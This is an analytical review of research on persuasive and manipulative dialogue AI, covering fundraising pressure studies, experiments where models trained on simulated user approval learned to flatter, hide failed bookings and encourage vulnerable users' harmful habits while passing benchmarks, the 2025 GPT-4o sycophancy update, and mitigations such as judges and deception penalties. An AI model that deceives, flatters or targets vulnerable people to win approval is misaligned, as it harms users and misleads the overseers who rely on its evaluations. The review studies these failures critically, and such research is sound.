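Research on fundraising shows that people give under social pressure. In a study published in 2012, Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier sent fundraisers door to door near Chicago. Some households received a flyer announcing when the fundraiser would come, which reduced the share that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When the flyer also let people tick a box to opt out of the visit, giving fell by 28% to 42%.

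Most of the lost donations were under $10, which suggests that many small donors had been giving to avoid an awkward refusal. The researchers estimated that the visits made the people approached worse off on average. A planner's reward would count those small donations as successes.

James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman found a similar pattern in 2017, when they placed Salvation Army bell ringers at the entrances to a supermarket. Ringers who said "please give" collected much more than silent ones, but they also drove many more shoppers to use another entrance to avoid the request, which a simulated donor can't do.

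Repeated requests can also make it harder for a charity to raise money later. In a 2018 study, Mette Trier Damgaard and Christina Gravert found that reminders increased donations but also led more people to unsubscribe from the charity's mailing list. If a planner were scored on a single conversation, its score would reflect only the increase in donations.

Appealing to guilt is less reliable than simply asking, especially when the attempt is obvious. In 1995, Robin Coulter and Mary Beth Pinto showed working mothers advertisements that used different amounts of guilt, and the strongest appeals tended to make them angry. Daniel O'Keefe, whose work Huang and colleagues cite in choosing their inappropriate strategies, reviewed experiments of this kind and found that more explicit appeals aroused more guilt but were less persuasive.

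These studies suggest that persistent asking could work on people, at least in the short term, while open shaming is more likely to backfire. They didn't test a chatbot that accuses one person of selfishness in a private conversation, or follow shamed donors to see if they gave less later. Huang and colleagues' warning that shaming could reduce future giving is therefore plausible but not yet directly supported.

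### What moved people in conversations with AI

The largest test with real donations didn't use shaming. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. After a written conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

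| Conversation partner | Participants | Extra donation per person, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,528 | 21.3p |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p |

Claude therefore raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9p higher.

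The researchers had told Claude to use concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, because an earlier experiment had found this approach effective. The result therefore shows that factual appeals can work very well, but not that Claude would have chosen them on its own. It also doesn't show that pressure would have done worse, since nobody instructed Claude to shame people. The canvassers' results provide little evidence about pressure either, because British fundraising rules forbid canvassers from putting undue pressure on donors.

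Claude may have used tactics besides facts. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven tactics in a questionnaire, including emotional appeals and making people expect to regret a refusal. The largest differences were 15.0 points for helping people plan how to act, 12.6 for moving from small commitments to larger ones (similar to the foot-in-the-door technique), and 10.3 for facts about the effect of a donation. But Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people who felt convinced may simply have given higher ratings on every tactic.

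Claude's speed could explain part of its lead. In a related experiment on political opinions, AI persuaded people more than elite debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The researchers didn't repeat this test with donations.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 to divide. They could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation, whether it was with Claude or with a canvasser. Those conversations were built around information, so the result doesn't show whether people would have given less later if they had been shamed.

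Opinions are also a poor guide to what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI increased the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points and also had sizable effects on behaviour such as donating to charity. But the paper found no evidence that the conversations' effects on attitudes were correlated with their effects on behaviour. A planner trained to make people more favourable towards a charity might learn little about how to get them to donate.

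*Train Yourself as an LLM* offers a rougher comparison. ChatGPT-4o asked some people to donate to Save the Children and tried to get money from others by any means, without naming a cause. The odds of payment were about 85% lower in the second group. Having a good cause may explain most of this difference, and the AI rarely used openly unethical tactics even when it was free to do so. Still, the result suggests that permission to use any means does little to make up for the lack of a reason to give.

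### Whether manipulative tactics change beliefs

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of manipulation directly. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and loneliness. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as making the person dependent on it, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

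The researchers then had GPT-4o score the transcripts using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine measures had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change, none of them statistically significant. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.14. Conversations rated as manipulative didn't reliably change people's minds more than others.

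This doesn't prove that manipulative tactics are useless. If the detectors often mislabel conversations, the errors could hide a real effect. The effect could also be hidden if a model uses more manipulation on people who are hard to persuade. The result also may not apply to charity appeals, because these participants wanted advice, whereas a donor knows the other side wants money.

The transcripts may contain other clues to how much people will change their minds. Predictions from four language models correlated with the actual changes in belief at 0.38 to 0.46. But the models also had each person's initial rating, which could explain part of the correlation. Someone who starts at 95, for example, has little room to move up.

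Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues on financial and emotional decisions. An AI given only a hidden aim shifted people towards harmful choices almost as much as one also given explicit psychological tactics. An AI with a particular goal can apparently steer people without being given manipulative tactics, so removing shaming and coercion from a dialogue planner's list of strategies would still leave it other ways to exert harmful influence.

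### What a planner might learn from real people

Training a planner on people's reactions might make shaming less common simply because people resist it, but the planner could learn other tactics that work better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from a study of political persuasion in conversations with 76,977 people in Britain.

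A model trained on 56,283 of these conversations predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. In later conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. With two open Llama models, this made conversations 2.32 percentage points more persuasive. It also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

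Training the same models to copy about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but didn't significantly increase persuasion. The loss of accuracy therefore came from selecting replies for their predicted effect on people rather than from additional training in general.

The problem was larger when the researchers combined the conditions that made AI most persuasive:

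| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in percentage points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

A person in the average condition would encounter about 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 6.6 in the most persuasive ones.

The false claims don't seem to have been especially persuasive because they were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no clear additional effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Accuracy may have fallen because the models were producing so many claims, rather than because people found false ones more convincing.

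That is only mildly reassuring, because people are unlikely to correct the problem. In the political conversations from the later study with debaters and canvassers, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If a model can produce invented facts more easily than real ones, a reward based on people's reactions won't discourage it from inventing them.

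These experiments don't show whether a planner trained on people would give up shaming. The system chose among replies written under the same instructions, and none of the eight strategies assigned to the models involved threats or shaming. Political opinions also differ from donations, which cost money.

Simulated donors probably exaggerate the value of shaming, but pressure probably wouldn't disappear if the donors were real people. Huang and colleagues observed inappropriate strategies increase over ten epochs, probably because the simulated donors can't walk away or break a promise. But persistent asking does raise money from people, so a planner rewarded for immediate donations would probably learn it.

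The planner would also have reason to make many specific claims about what a small gift can achieve. Donors would benefit from hearing those claims if they were true, which they could be. But people can recognise an insult immediately, while most won't make the effort to check what £1 buys for a child when they are only giving £1. Rewarding the planner for money received instead of promises would correct the advantage that simulation gives to shaming. Neither that change nor a penalty when donors change their minds would do much to prevent invented figures, because a donor who never discovers the lie has no reason to take the money back.

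## Language models trained directly on approval or sales

The speaking model can make up a number even if "deception" isn't on the planner's list of strategies. Developers also train language models on people's reactions without a planner. These models have no list of strategies, so any manipulation has to emerge in their own wording. Experiments on them can test whether manipulation appears when nobody offers it as an option, which Huang and colleagues' experiment could not test.

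### Training on a simulated thumbs up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, to win approval from simulated users. Chat providers get this kind of feedback free when people click thumbs up or thumbs down. Each click rates a single reply, but standard preference training compares two replies to the same message, so the paper used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples.

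Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model talked to simulated users for one or two turns, starting from situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written.
2. A second language model, usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, predicted how the user would rate each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers weighted the possible ratings by their probabilities, so a 60% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 8 counted as 7.4.
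3. The top sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. With 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. KTO made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. The next round began with the updated model.

This procedure can make a model more indulgent with each round, even if it produces no outrageous replies at the start. If the ten best-rated replies are slightly more indulgent than the rest, the model becomes slightly more indulgent, and the next round selects the most indulgent of its new replies.

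| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling, theft or drug use | Encourage the habit, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, ignore the failure or cast doubt on the plan |
| Advice on risky acts | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
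| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. Before training, the model showed almost no harmful behaviour apart from some of its advice on risky acts and a tendency to agree with users about politics. In one conversation after training, a pharmacist with a gambling habit says she is considering selling medication from her pharmacy. The model calls the plan clever, describes the theft as borrowing and advises her on how to avoid notice. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in three sizes of Gemma 2, Google's open model, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

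The researchers' instructions made some manipulative tactics easy to find, although nobody gave these models a list of them. In therapy conversations about overspending, the researchers told the rating model that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", so the trained model only had to agree to be rated well. In booking help, they told the assistant that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, and they told the rating model that the user dislikes errors. The assistant could therefore get a higher rating by lying about errors, though nobody told it to lie.

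Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took a risk had a good experience. The results therefore show that training on approval can override a small model's safety training when users reward harm, but not how often real users reward it.

### How the model singled out 2% of users

In the first runs, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could raise the ratings they gave. That assumption is especially unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people who want to stop drinking would object to a therapist who encouraged them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users with others who gave high ratings for good advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating the other 98% properly.

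The model could tell them apart because each conversation began with notes about the user, much like the memory feature of a commercial chatbot. The notes described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The highest total reward came from checking the notes and encouraging only the gameable users. A model that encouraged everybody would have received poor ratings from nearly all users, and one that encouraged nobody would have missed the high ratings from the 2%.

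In one example, a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days tells the model he is struggling to stay awake at work. When the model is given notes that describe him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it tells him to take a small dose. When the notes describe him as open to other ways of managing stress, it responds to the same message by suggesting exercise or meditation. Gameable users made up 10% of the users this model had trained with.

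An explicit note about gullibility is an unusually strong clue, so Williams and colleagues tried weaker and stranger ones, this time with half the users gameable:

- When only the user's message hinted at what they wanted to hear, the model learned to target gameable users, and faster than with the notes.
- When the hints were subtle, it had difficulty after one message but not after two.
- When the opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the user's next reply. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.
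- When the only difference was a liking for red or blue, it learned to target the users who liked red, again faster than with notes about gullibility.

The test with colours shows that the model can learn when to give a harmful reply from a feature that predicts which users will reward it, without understanding vulnerability. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed learning by making the safety-trained model more careful.

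A weak clue that is enough to target gameable users when they make up half of all users may not be enough when they make up only 2%. Suppose a harmful reply gains as many rating points with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. It then raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any clue that is more common among them is enough. If 2% are, the odds before any clue are 2 to 98, so the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A note that appears only in gameable users' records meets this requirement, but an ambiguous remark probably doesn't. The 2% result therefore depends on the model having good information about its users, which a chatbot with a long memory of conversations may well have.

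Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. If a model gives harmful replies to 2% of users, a tester who reads 30 random conversations has a 55% chance of seeing none. A standard benchmark may never include the clue that triggers these replies. Williams and colleagues ran two tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Even the models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference.

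Asking a model to reason before it replied did not help either. The researchers instructed it to question its own motives repeatedly in a private scratchpad. It almost always justified the harmful advice by claiming that the advice would benefit the user, and its notes sometimes mentioned using the person's dependence on it. Williams and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these notes may not be evidence of intent. They also made the scratchpad instructions deliberately extreme, because the model's explanations had otherwise been vague.

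### Safety data and a judge that rejects bad examples

Williams and colleagues tested two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first mixed examples of safe behaviour, taken from an Anthropic dataset and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. This reduced harmful behaviour in therapy conversations only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the model had become safer.

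The second method used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. An outside judge should easily see that praise for theft doesn't deserve a thumbs up, even if the user gives it one. The researchers tried a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, a five-point scale with scores above 2 rejected, and a version that used rejected conversations as bad examples. The judge often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best everywhere, and using the five-point scale with the bad examples did not combine their benefits.

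In booking help, the judge stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. For example, it suggested other dates or destinations to a traveller who had mentioned a fear of monkeys in Bali. This is arguably worse, because a traveller will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist but may never learn why the assistant advised against the trip. The judge was given the tool's error message and instructions that listed hiding errors as an example of deception, yet it still let many of these conversations through.

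The new tactic came partly from the template for the tool's error messages, which included an instruction not to suggest booking after a failure. Discouraging a trip goes only slightly further than not suggesting one. But nobody told the model to present the change of plan as being good for the traveller.

The judge failed for a different reason in therapy talk and politics. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Filtering doesn't change what users reward, so if the most indulgent reply that passes the judge always gets the highest rating, each round of training still pushes the model towards indulgence.

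### Competing for customers, voters and likes

Williams and colleagues told some of their simulated users to welcome harmful replies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) gave their audience no such instruction and told their models to stick to the facts. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for candidates for Congress and social media posts about news articles.

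For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 characters, each of whom commented on the versions and chose one. Many of the characters seem to come from films. The two published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the version that most of the audience preferred, and the researchers discard the other. Text feedback adds a second task, which is to predict what the audience said:

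loss = −log π(preferred version) − λ · Σ log π(commentᵢ)

Here π is the probability the model gives to a text, and training lowers the loss by raising these probabilities. The sum covers all 20 comments, and El and Zou set the weight λ to 1. The extra term can teach the model why a pitch appealed to customers, but neither method rewards accuracy.

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The two kinds of percentage are not comparable. The gains are percentage points above an even split in direct contests with the untrained model, so "6.3%" means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the time. Simulated customers had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise. The increases in harm are relative,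 and most start from a low base:

| Setting | Gain, and how the model was trained | Rise in harm, and how the model was trained | Harmful messages, before and after | Rise in harm for the model with the reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 points (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | 14.0% (Llama, text feedback) | 2.28% to 2.60% | 5.7% |
| Elections | 4.9 points (Llama, text feedback) | 22.3% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | 5.70% to 6.97% | 26.2% |
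| Social media | 7.5 points (Qwen, text feedback) | 188.6% (Qwen, text feedback) | 1.66% to 4.79% | 188.6% |

The social media figures both come from the same trained model. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two elections figures come from different language models.

The sales result is also very weak. It amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand, and the whole increase comes from one of the three times El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages. In the other two runs, GPT-4o flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training. The social media result is much more stable, with 1.6% to 1.8% flagged before training and 4.7% to 4.9% afterwards in every run.

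"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source. In one example, an article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gives 80. That error is unacceptable, but it isn't clearly an attempt to manipulate readers. The measure would also miss false claims without numbers, such as an invented quotation.

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts. With text feedback, disinformation in these posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though the posts became more popular. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' gains were about as large or larger, but harm rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations. Populist language and misleading sales pitches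 became more common on average with both audiences. With the second audience, disinformation in campaign speeches did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell. A model can therefore become more popular without becoming more harmful, and the audience affects which harms increase.

### Are the false claims what wins?

Invented numbers can explain only a small part of Qwen's improvement on social media. After training, about three more posts per hundred contained them. Even if each of those posts had gone from an even chance of winning to a certain win, the overall win rate would have risen by only 1.6 points, not the reported 7.5. Other exaggerations may have helped too, but most of the improvement must come from something else, such as livelier writing.

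El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% rate with simulated customers, so the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. But at the measured rate of 2.60%, only about one of the 49 trained descriptions would have been misleading, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether deception works on people.

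Training on winning pitches can still make false claims more common when those claims contribute little to success. Suppose that 2% of a model's pitches contain an invented detail, and that these pitches beat honest ones 60% of the time. They then make up about 2.4% of the winners. If the model reproduces what it trains on, one round of training raises the rate by a fifth, close to many of the increases El and Zou report. Ten rounds with the same advantage would raise it to about 11%.

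This calculation is the same whether customers liked the invented detail or something else in the same pitch. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) isolated the second possibility by deliberately training a model to use the word "AI" mainly in its better answers. GPT-4.1, which ranked the answers, had no preference for the word itself. But further training on its rankings raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%, because a ranking shows which answer was preferred but not why.

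This may also help explain why Williams and colleagues found much more extreme behaviour than El and Zou did. Williams and colleagues trained their model in repeated rounds on its latest replies, while El and Zou trained theirs in one pass through a fixed set of examples. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study also directly preferred harmful replies, whereas El and Zou's customers seem to have rewarded them only slightly, if at all.

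### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Both experiments used simulated feedback, which has the weaknesses already described. The best-documented case with real users is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

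The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the problem. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily.

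Testing before the release failed to catch the model's sycophancy, as one would expect from Williams and colleagues' benchmark results. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it because of those positive results. A trial that counts thumbs up can't reveal whether a model has learned to earn thumbs up it doesn't deserve, and this trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward.

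This is still weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish measurements of how much each change contributed. It also did not report that the model lied to users to obtain approval. The case shows that a reward that includes real users' approval can accompany a harmful shift in a widely used product, and that ordinary testing can miss the shift.

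A less harmful case isolates the effect of approval better. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to attract "love" reactions, which users tend to give at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the original model to 2.8% in the most strongly trained one, which in some conversations said goodbye at every turn. Nobody had suggested this tactic, and a simulated user would probably not have rewarded it unless its designers had noticed when real users give "love" reactions.

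In a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback also led models to mislead evaluators about whether their answers to factual and coding questions were correct. Users' feedback could be easier to exploit, because a user who asks a chatbot for support may want a particular answer, whereas those evaluators were judging answers for researchers.

### Choosing a tactic and discovering one

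The dialogue planners and the directly trained models differ in where the harmful tactic came from, who rewarded it and what the researchers counted:

| | Source of the tactic | Source of the feedback | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues' planners | A list written by the researchers | GPT-4.1 in simulated conversations | How often the planner chose an inappropriate strategy |
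| Williams and colleagues | The model's own replies, in situations that favoured harm | Llama-3-8B-Instruct or GPT-4o-mini as the user | Harm or deception in the replies, and risky acts by simulated users |
| El and Zou | The model's own messages, despite instructions to be faithful | GPT-4o-mini as 20 audience members | Messages that GPT-4o flagged as harmful |
| GPT-4o update | The model's own replies | Real users' clicks, combined with other rewards | No published figures |

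Training can reinforce a tactic only if the model sometimes produces it, so discovering a new tactic is harder than selecting one the model already uses. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, agreement and omission required only small changes to ordinary replies. None of these experiments produced open threats or shaming, which Huang and colleagues list as tactics. That may be because the audience had nothing to concede. A user who can click thumbs down has little reason to reward a threat, while a seller who gives in to one makes the concession a bargaining planner is trained to obtain.

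The tactics that did emerge (flattery, false reassurance and hidden errors) suit a reward that depends on pleasing people, because they all leave the user satisfied for a while. They are most relevant to emotional support, where the planner's reward also depends on how the other person appears to feel. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery experiment is a closer comparison for price negotiation, because it found that a model trained for profit became less honest even though it wasn't given a list of dishonest moves.

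Some newer planners allow both selection and discovery. Ma and colleagues' CSTPO trains the wording as well as the choice of strategy. If a developer removed every inappropriate strategy from the list, the model could still learn to write a false deadline under "counter-offer", and Huang and colleagues' adoption rate would be zero despite the false deadline.

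## What has been tried to prevent it

### Removing strategies from the list

In planners such as PPDPP, training changes which strategy the planner chooses but not the model that writes the sentences. Removing threats and shaming from the planner's list of strategies therefore guarantees that it won't learn to choose them, and doing so takes almost no effort.

But the speaking model can still bluff, as it did for the mattress buyer. Deng and colleagues' instruction for "answer a question", for example, is "Please provide information about the product, year, usage, etc.", which doesn't require the information to be true. A buyer following this instruction could falsely claim that the maker has recalled the sofa. If the seller had just refused an offer, the buyer could also make a threat by mentioning that the site suspends sellers who get complaints.

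Training can even make deceptive messages more common. Suppose the speaking model often invents recent sales when instructed to inform, and the simulated seller responds as if they were real. The planner then gets more reward by choosing "inform", so it learns to rely on the lies even though none of its strategies is called deception.

Removing every strategy that is open to abuse would leave the planner very few to choose from. Emotion appeal is the obvious one to remove from Zhang and colleagues' list for charity persuasion, since the speaking model could word it as "children go hungry because of people like you". But the model can also make up a personal story, cite a false record in a credibility appeal or invent a figure under "donation information".

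### Penalising false beliefs

Another remedy is to subtract something from the reward for misconduct, which requires a way to measure it. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, developed a measure of deception that looks at what the listener ends up believing. Two language models hold a conversation about a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a house has a garage. After each of the speaker's messages, a language model estimates which facts the listener now believes. The measure, called belief misalignment, is

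misalignment = (wrong beliefs at the end − wrong beliefs at the start) / number of speaker's messages

If a buyer is wrong about one fact at the start and about three after four messages, the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. It is negative if the buyer has moved closer to the truth. The researchers then rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1.

Counting lies isn't enough, as one example shows. A customer asks a shop's support agent whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The customer ends up falsely believing that the laptop has a touchscreen, is light and has a long battery life. But the agent never directly lied, and a judge looking for deceptive messages flags none.

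Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight language models in four settings: a house sale, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and the division of a set of items. Average misalignment was highest in the charity appeal, at 0.51, and lowest in the division of items, at 0.36. The charity persuader had to contend with the fact that only 65% of donations went directly to helping children, compared with over 80% at competing charities. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deception, and their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.58 to 0.74 with four other measures.

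The measure treats leaving a false belief uncorrected as neutral, and the model that estimates beliefs can make strange mistakes. One of the paper's examples shows both problems. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children and has no dedicated team, and the researchers attribute the conversation's score of 0.25 to these omissions. But the donor already believed the opposite on both points before the conversation, so those beliefs add nothing to the score. It comes entirely from two other beliefs in the final estimate, one of which is that the charity won't set up a kitchen in Kenya, although the worker talked about almost nothing else.

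The researchers trained a model to reduce misalignment in only one of the four settings, the house sale:

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, without further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, trained for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, trained for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, trained against misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

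KTO is the method that Williams and colleagues used to train on thumbs up and thumbs down, and PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Abdulhai and colleagues' main result is a fall in misalignment from 0.49 to 0.11, a reduction of 77.6%. They write that this came without a significant sacrifice in performance, but the task reward fell by a quarter. It's hard to say how much of that drop came from training for honesty, because the version trained only for task reward did no better. The training procedure may have worked poorly for this purpose. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations looks like a better tradeoff, since it halved misalignment with almost no loss in performance.

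The 77.6% is a fall in a score based on how the buyer's beliefs change, not in the number of lies. Before rescaling, scores in the house sale generally ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear over that range, a buyer whose beliefs get neither better nor worse scores 0.67. The untrained seller's 0.49 would then mean that buyers were usually better informed after the conversation than before it, and that training made the seller more informative still. That would be a useful result, but it wouldn't show that training turned a deceptive seller into an honest one.

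The researchers used the same measure to test whether instructing models to be honest helps. In the house sale, the instruction lowered misalignment for two of the eight models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2, but raised it by at least 0.07 for three others. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. The researchers suggest that models overcorrect, such as by adding too many caveats. Or the measure may be unreliable, since a sound measure of deception should rarely give a model a higher score when it is told to be honest than when it is told to lie.

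A penalty on false beliefs would discourage a dialogue planner from inventing sales or making false final offers, provided that the list of facts used to check beliefs included the buyer's real limit. It would not discourage pressure, because a seller who gives in to a sincere threat, or a donor who gives in to shaming, may believe nothing false. The list of facts is also easy to write for a house but much harder to write for a distressed person's situation.

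### Rewarding fairness as well as price

A developer could instead give the planner reasons to leave something for the other side. Dao and Liao (2025), in *One Planner To Guide Them All!*, train a planner called PADPP for several goals at once. In negotiation, these are the price, fairness and reaching a deal. The reward is a weighted sum,

reward = w₁ · price gain + w₂ · fairness + w₃ · deal

with weights that add up to 1. PADPP practises with randomly chosen weights, so whoever deploys it can set new ones without retraining. In the paper's illustration, a buyer that cares about profit offers $120 for a $150 bicycle as its "final offer" and gets a refusal. A buyer that cares about fairness pays $135.

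The weights can determine whether the planner pushes for a lower price. For the earlier item, listed at $600 with a buyer's target of $400, suppose fairness is 1 minus the gap between the two sides' shares of the $200 in dispute. A deal at $500 then has a price gain of 0.5 and a fairness of 1, while a deal at $420 has a price gain of 0.9 and a fairness of 0.2. If price and fairness count equally and everything else is the same, the $500 deal scores 0.75 and the $420 deal 0.55, so the planner has no reason to push for the lower price. With weights of 0.8 on price and 0.2 on fairness, the $500 deal scores 0.60 and the $420 deal 0.76. In this example, the $420 deal scores higher whenever price has more than twice the weight of fairness.

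This reward, like the usual one, doesn't depend on how the buyer gets its price. The deploying company can also turn the safeguard off by changing a number, so it protects the seller only as long as the company chooses to keep it on.

Dao and Liao report that PADPP did better than planners that had to be retrained for each set of weights. With equal weights, retrained versions of PPDPP, DPDP and TRIP succeeded in only about 13% of negotiations. Dao and Liao also had two people judge 20 dialogues for whether there was a deal, how equitable it was and how much the buyer benefited, but not for honesty or pressure.

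*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) deals with a different fault in the reward, the critic's errors, by removing the critic. A seller negotiates contracts with seven to ten terms, and a program calculates its gain from the final terms, with a fixed penalty if there is no deal. The seller therefore can't benefit from a critic's mistaken verdict, as planners in emotional support could. But it is rewarded only for its own gain and trains against a prompted buyer that never learns to defend itself, so it still has an incentive to exploit that buyer.

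### A judge and rules in a system that calls hotels

The most relevant test in real use comes from Fliggy, Alibaba's travel platform. Its agent phones hotel managers and asks them to lower their room prices. In training it, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, combined three signals in a method called REPO. A reward model trained on human preferences gives each reply a score. A language model acting as a judge deducts points for bad conduct, and automatic rules check the text for forbidden patterns. For replies with a positive preference score,

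total reward = preference score × (1 + E/100)

where E is the sum of the judge's and the rules' points, limited to between −100 and 100. For replies with a negative score, the sign before E changes, so that bad conduct makes the reward worse there too.

The rules do little to prevent over-promising, which the company wanted to stop. They mostly catch formatting faults, such as mixed languages or leaked reasoning, and internal terms such as "work-order". The judge has to spot promises the agent can't keep, such as a call-back. It deducts 20 points for going beyond the agent's role and 30 for treating a manager's silence as agreement, which protects the manager.

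However, these deductions are easy to outweigh. Suppose a false promise raises a reply's preference score from 0.6 to 0.8. After losing 20 points, the reply still scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, more than the honest version. Because E can't go below −100, even the worst conduct only reduces a positive score to zero.

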